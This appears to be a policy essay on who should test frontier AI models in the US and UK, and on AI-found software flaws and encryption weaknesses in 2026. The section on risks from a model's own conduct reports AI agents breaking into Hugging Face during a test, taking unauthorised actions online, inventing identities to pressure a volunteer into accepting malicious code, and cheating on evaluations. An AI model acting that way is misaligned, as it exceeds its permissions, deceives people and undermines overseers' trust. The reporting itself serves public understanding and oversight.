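Yet a civilian agency can also keep test questions secret. In August NIST started a programme that does this by running models on hidden data. It began with image analysis, including in quantum science, rather than security risks, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). The case for the NSA is stronger where a test draws on real intelligence, such as an unpatched flaw or a foreign government's defences. CAISI would need cleared staff and secure computers to run such a test.

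Cairncross defended the programme's loose structure at the Black Hat security conference, saying that a formal regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. He wanted a flexible arrangement that let companies and the government exchange information and react quickly. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump who had fought the earlier draft, said that the shorter 30-day period let companies take part without delaying their releases.

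Some Democrats also accept a large role for intelligence agencies. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking and defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too. His argument justifies giving the NSA early access, but another body could still decide which models the programme covers.

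### The case against secret criteria and a single judge

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, agrees that governments should review dangerous models before release, but objects to how the US government does it. In De Mooy's view, a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to see it. Export rules have worked this way for decades. Their limits, such as encryption key length or processor speed, are public, while officials keep their assessment methods secret.

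A comparable public limit for AI is hard to find. Biden's rules set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. A company knows this number in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms need less computation for the same ability, and a little extra training can greatly change what a model can do. De Mooy would use a public number only to decide which models need a closer look, and would combine it with tests of what they can do. The government could also publish the types of hacking skill it tests for without revealing the questions.

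The order does not specify what happens if the NSA has not finished after 30 days, or if it and the company disagree about a repair. It also sets no public standard for trusted partners. Early access could give a bank a security advantage over its competitors. By August, about 100 organisations had early access. De Mooy called this an industrial policy without accountability.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA's dual role of setting the standard and judging models against it. If the threshold is badly chosen, no outside expert can notice. Outside experts caught the errors in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, but nobody outside the government has announced a similar review of the AI benchmark. The order requires the director to consult other agencies, but they can only advise.

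Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, pointed out that the order contains no terms on privacy or civil liberties, no role for GAO and no duty to give Congress an unclassified summary. The models were trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people, and an agency that intercepts communications would see the models first. Responding to a similar concern, Kosiba said that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. Surveillance law still applies to the agency, and the order must comply with it. But after the phone records programme, many critics will not be satisfied with the agency's own assurance.

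Gathering details of unreleased models in one place also creates a risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that these details would make federal systems an attractive target, and the NSA has lost secrets before, to Snowden and the Shadow Brokers.

### Risks from a model's own conduct

The benchmark measures only how well a model can hack. Someone could use that skill for an attack, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July, an OpenAI model working as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agent from the internet and had loosened its safeguards for the test.

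A month later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, and listed 19 separate cases. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, invented several online identities and used them to press the project's volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no real damage.

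A skills test would show that such an agent could write malicious code, but not that it might use that code without instructions. De Mooy adds that the danger increasingly comes from several agents working together, which testing one model at a time could miss.

The gap comes mainly from the security framing, which treats AI as a tool that criminals or foreign governments might misuse. It would remain even if the order had given the same cyber benchmark to CAISI. But placing the work elsewhere has made the gap harder to fill, because CAISI had started to study this kind of problem. Its research blog describes how agents cheat on evaluations, but the people best placed to discover more of this behaviour have mostly stopped publishing their findings.

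### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain also adopted a security framing, renaming its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, the AI Security Institute in 2025. But it kept the institute in a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, rather than moving it to GCHQ, which had taken over cyber security work in 2016. The table compares the British institute with the two American programmes.

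| | NSA-led testing | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Defense | Commerce | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Money | Existing agency budgets | $10 million a year, plus a federal loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| Published in summer 2026 | No test results or framework | Assessment of a Chinese open-weight model | Unauthorised actions by American models |
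| Own power to stop a release | None under Executive Order 14409 | None | None |

The figure for the British institute's budget is an estimate based on two comparisons. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer, which counted the loan, put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's and found that the British institute had more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the difference is consistent with the gap in their budgets.

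The British institute has close links with intelligence agencies. It works with the NCSC, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as interim director. British intelligence agencies said they had access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Intelligence agencies can therefore get early access to a model without running the body that tests it.

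The comparison has limits. The main companies Britain tests are American, so it risks less by publishing their failures, and it cannot easily stop them from releasing a model. The institute depends on their cooperation and might lose access if it embarrassed them too often. Britain might also be more secretive about a model its own intelligence agencies relied on. Even so, the institute published its August findings about two of the world's most important AI companies, while the American unit with the closest mandate was publishing almost nothing.

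### Proposals to check or replace the NSA's role

Liu's proposal would change the least. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check models against the government's standards. These centres already have secure buildings and experts with security clearances, and they take no money from AI companies. Officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

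This would add a second opinion without exposing secrets, and it could begin without a new law. But most of the centres Liu names depend on Pentagon money and may hesitate to contradict the NSA. Outside organisations can also miss errors, as Battelle did when it worked on Homeland Security's bioterrorism model. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by letting the centres publish how many times they disagreed with the NSA. Another federation paper, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies still choose who tests their models.

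De Mooy mainly proposes procedural rules. The government would have a fixed time to review a model, after which the company could release it unless officials invoked a specific law. Officials would have to give written reasons and let the company appeal to a different authority. Each year they would publish how many models they had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. These rules would answer most of the complaints about arbitrary decisions without revealing any test questions, but they would do less to show whether the tests were any good.

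Only Congress could make such rules last, since a president can revoke an executive order. In mid-2026 a House committee worked on the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's existing duties into law, allow it $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have given CAISI $100 million and the job of licensing private auditors. Some lawmakers considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because the Commerce Department's main task is to promote business. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that Congress could create an independent authority instead.

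By early December three major proposals were before Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

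These bills would give a civilian department the legal authority that CAISI lacks. But a new regulator with CAISI's current budget would probably depend on the NSA's classified results, much as NIST depended on the NSA's cryptographers after 1987. It would need enough money to run its own tests and enough staff with security clearances to question the NSA's tests.

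## Software flaws and encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

US policymakers were still arguing over who should test AI models when the models began to produce findings that required action. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet.

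Both kinds of finding raised the equities problem again. This time private companies had the knowledge first, and the NSA had to get it from them or find it itself.

### Who decides what happens to a software flaw

Whoever runs the model first decides how to disclose the flaws it finds. A company that finds a flaw in someone else's software normally tells the maker privately, waits for a patch and then publishes the details. This works well for one flaw but badly for thousands, because people still have to confirm each report, write the patch and check that it breaks nothing else. If a model finds 2,000 flaws and ten engineers can each handle two a week, the last patch will arrive almost two years later. Until then, anyone who stole the list could exploit the many flaws still unpatched.

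In July 2026, the month after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his administration announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to handle this backlog. It belongs to the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Suppliers of open-source software also take part. Officials described a process with roughly these steps:

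1. Flaws arrive through an intake platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to build. Some come from AI models, including Mythos.
2. The clearinghouse confirms that each flaw is real and looks for duplicates, so that two teams do not waste time on the same one.
3. Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws matter most and work on repairs.
4. A coordination hub shares the results with the organisations that need them.

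Gold Eagle was already taking in flaws when officials announced it, but they were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. Collecting flaws before that system is ready carries some risk. The Shadow Brokers' theft showed how much damage one agency's stolen collection could do, and a national clearinghouse could hold far more flaws.

The choice of the Treasury is reassuring because its main interest in a flaw is protecting banks. The Pentagon's role is less clear, because The Record does not specify whether the NSA or Cyber Command takes part or what they can see. The officials it quotes talked about finding and fixing flaws, but none addressed whether an agency could use a submitted flaw for spying before the maker fixed it, or whether submissions go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

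Two existing sets of rules may partly answer this. The first is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Gold Eagle relies on. The act lets federal agencies use threat information from companies only to protect computer systems and for a few other purposes, such as investigating serious crimes. Breaking into a foreign ministry does not easily fit these purposes, though a government lawyer might argue that spying on hackers protects American systems. The act was due to expire in September 2026, and an official warned that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed it.

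The VEP charter is harder to apply. A new submission could qualify for review, but the charter's exemption for flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly probably covers most of what a repair scheme receives. A public promise that no agency will exploit a submitted flaw would remove the doubt. It would also help recruit companies, which may withhold flaws if they suspect the NSA of searching their submissions for flaws to exploit.

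### The NSA's own use of the models

Even a strict promise about Gold Eagle would leave the NSA free to find the same flaws itself. The agency was reportedly already evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in foreign networks. Evaluating the model doesn't mean using it to break in, but a model that did well would be an obvious tool for that. Foreign networks run much of the same commercial software as American ones, so a flaw the NSA finds while studying a Chinese network may also leave a hospital in Ohio open to attack.

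The VEP's definition of a newly discovered flaw does not depend on whether a person or a machine found it, so the NSA should submit the flaws its models find unless one of the charter's exceptions applies. But if the models found 1,000 in a year and the review board discussed each for fifteen minutes, every monthly meeting would last about 21 hours. The board could follow the advice of the agencies' experts on most of them, but then the NSA's judgement would count for more, since its staff would know the flaws best.

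An abundance of flaws could also make the NSA more willing to disclose them, because an agency that can soon find another way into a network loses little by reporting the first. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the models run out of flaws to find, and nobody outside the companies and the agencies has the data to estimate that.

### Why a secret flaw loses value faster

RAND estimated a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent at a time when finding flaws required scarce specialists. The rate should rise as more groups acquire capable models, although no one has yet measured by how much.

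For illustration, suppose that groups with such a model search independently, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of finding a particular flaw. With *n* groups, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 1 − 0.9^*n*. Putting that yearly chance into the earlier formula gives the chance over five years.

| Groups searching | Found within one year | Found within five years | Time until discovery is more likely than not |
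|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 6.6 years |
| 5 | 41% | 93% | 16 months |
| 10 | 65% | 99.5% | 8 months |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 4 months |

With ten groups searching, someone else would probably find a flaw before the VEP board's first yearly review of the decision to keep it secret. The board could review such flaws every month or set a deadline for the government to disclose them.

The groups would not really search independently. If several use the same model, a flaw that one of them finds should be easier than average for the others to find, which would make secrecy even less valuable. But software may contain so many flaws that different searches rarely turn up the same one. The table also counts every discovery the same way, whether the finder is a criminal or a company that gets the flaw repaired. The NSA's secret loses its value either way, but the discovery harms the public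 only if the finder is a criminal.

Faster disclosure has its own risks. AI should also help attackers work out more quickly what a patch fixes, and a health service that receives hundreds of urgent patches in a month may do even worse at installing them than Britain's did before WannaCry. These risks justify ranking flaws and spreading out the repairs, as Gold Eagle is supposed to do, but they don't justify using the flaws for spying in the meantime.

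### The weaknesses in encryption

A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every product that uses the method, and no single manufacturer can repair it. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying the prime numbers 53 and 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering them from 3,233 takes more work. When the number to be factored is hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can recover the primes in a useful time on an ordinary computer. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut that reduces this work, though the remaining work may still be enormous.

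The companies have not published their numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. If breaking a key takes 2^112 steps, an attacker whose machine performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 165 million years. A shortcut that made the attack a million times faster would cut this to 165 years. Bank accounts would not be in immediate danger, but a government that could build a few hundred such machines would have reason to start planning, and another shortcut might follow.

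In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

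VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA did not name the algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would cover much of everyday encryption.

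The companies also wanted to prevent confusion with a different discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published an attack on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several post-quantum systems rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in such a grid. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. The attack would also need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

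*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared the lattice findings privately in November before publishing them. The company had therefore published an attack that nobody could carry out and withheld one that someone might eventually be able to use. This distinction is sensible, but outsiders have to trust the company to make it correctly.

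### The request to pause

The private discussions began in the summer. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The administration then asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies had complied.

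Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had paused this work at the NSA's request, according to a story published in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic had held back such work since October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond to Reuters. The joint statement mentions tighter security and new safeguards to stop models from helping with attacks, but no pause.

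According to the same sources, the NSA was also considering three lasting restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-assisted codebreaking.

The NSA had shown companies its proposals, but Reuters could not find out whether they would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally handled encryption export controls. Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

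OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a large government role, telling a podcast that the government had an unusually strong interest in encryption and was right to decide "who sees what when". Others at the companies were less happy, and one of Reuters' sources complained that leading American firms were at a standstill just as everyone was worrying about old algorithms.

### The public warning

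On 2 December the NSA told the owners and makers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A medical record that must stay private for twenty years is at risk if it is copied now and someone can break its encryption in ten, even if the hospital changes its systems next year.

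The NSA advised organisations to list the vulnerable algorithms they use and to build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap algorithms quickly. Some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life, so a bad purchase could leave a weakness that only a costly replacement would remove. Otto (2026) pointed out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA already had a deadline of 1 January 2027 under CNSA 2.0, its approved set of algorithms for national security systems.

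Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call that night. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. In March, Google had recommended 2029 as the deadline for everyone. All of them could act quickly because NIST, a civilian agency, already had post-quantum standards ready when the NSA gave its warning.

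The warning also caused much confusion. The NSA called the danger a "significant threat", but that same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By Saturday an American official was assuring people that they did not need to hoard food.

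Clearer numbers might have calmed people, but they could also have helped attackers, because someone who knows that a shortcut exists, and roughly how good it is, can use a capable model to look for it. The agencies could at least have issued one statement instead of two with different emphases.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully and that defenders may need time before the details become public (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser 2026). She welcomed cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but opposed slowing the research itself.

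Her first reason is that people trust an encryption system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so an absence of known attacks means little if nobody has looked for them. Her second is that a pause would not stop an adversary from making mathematical discoveries, since nobody can assume these will stay within one country or a few companies. She also hopes AI will help establish the minimum work an attack requires, which would let designers choose safe key sizes.

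Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, but her argument is consistent with the history of public encryption standards. Outsiders broke two post-quantum candidates in 2022, before anyone depended on them. If AI companies stop testing the surviving designs just as the world adopts them, a similar weakness could stay hidden until it is much more expensive to fix.

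Geo News also quotes Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, as predicting that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A pause from October until the companies finish converting their own systems in mid-2027 would last eight or nine months, about three times that estimated lead.

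The comparison is rough, because a pause in cryptography does not slow a company's other work, and a Chinese company would still have to choose to attack the same problem. The best argument for a pause is that American companies are ahead. If only they are close to a practical attack, further progress creates something others could steal while most of the world still uses the old encryption, and a short pause could give the world useful time to replace it. A pause becomes harder to defend as others catch up, and most organisations will take far longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to change their systems.

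A narrower pause would meet many of these objections. Companies could stop improving attacks on RSA and elliptic curves, which everyone should be abandoning anyway, but keep testing the post-quantum replacements. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the NSA distinguished between the two in its request. Anthropic published its lattice attack after its reported pause began, but it may have finished the work earlier.

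### Defender or interested party

VandeHei called the government's handling of the episode "smart, proactive thinking". The best evidence for this view is the public warning, which the NSA issued sooner than the companies expected. It urged everyone to switch to encryption that should resist both the new attacks and quantum computers. Foreign governments can follow the same advice, so an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weakness would have had good reason to stay quiet, as the NSA did for years about the flaw behind EternalBlue.

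The NSA still has a conflict of interest despite the warning. If it has stored foreign messages protected by the old encryption, a practical attack would let it read them even if the senders switch systems now, and some foreign networks will be slow to switch. The NSA could gain from being the only body that continues the research, even while it sincerely protects American systems. No public evidence shows that it has used the new weaknesses in this way.

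Without the dates that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld, outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew about a real weakness before it warned the public. Several months passed between the first private discussions and the public warning, but the companies may not have had a firm result at the start, and they had to coordinate with the government before saying anything.

The proposal to let the NSA see findings first deserves more suspicion than the warning. It would give the agency an advantage over defenders every time, and Reuters described no deadline for passing findings on. The government could reduce the problem by sending each finding to the NSA, NIST and CISA at the same time and limiting how long the NSA could delay disclosure. There is a precedent for informing civilian agencies too, since the companies had already told CAISI, a civilian unit, about their progress.

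### What changes when companies make the discovery

IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years, but only a small team at one company had to stay silent. In 2026, two companies separately found encryption weaknesses within months of each other, and a third reported progress. The companies have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, but a weakness that several companies can find in a single year is unlikely to stay secret for that long.

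The government also has less control over the decision. The VEP governs how agencies handle flaws and does not bind companies. It is designed for flaws that a product's maker can patch, and a mathematical method has no such maker. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", but did not name a procedure or say which body decided. Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research does not protect the companies' work either, because it covers only government-funded research.

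Companies have to protect their own systems, so they have a reason to warn people about flaws, and spies may not share that reason. But companies also sell the models that could carry out the attacks, and they depend on the government's goodwill. A company that remembers the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may agree to a government request it considers unwise without being ordered to, which would leave a court with no order to review.

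Their staff are also harder to fit into a system of secrecy. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, most of whom could not easily get a US clearance. One of the Reuters sources said that the government might classify discoveries made by some foreign cryptographers, who would then lose the right to read their own work. They could move to a laboratory abroad and take with them much of the knowledge the rules were meant to protect.
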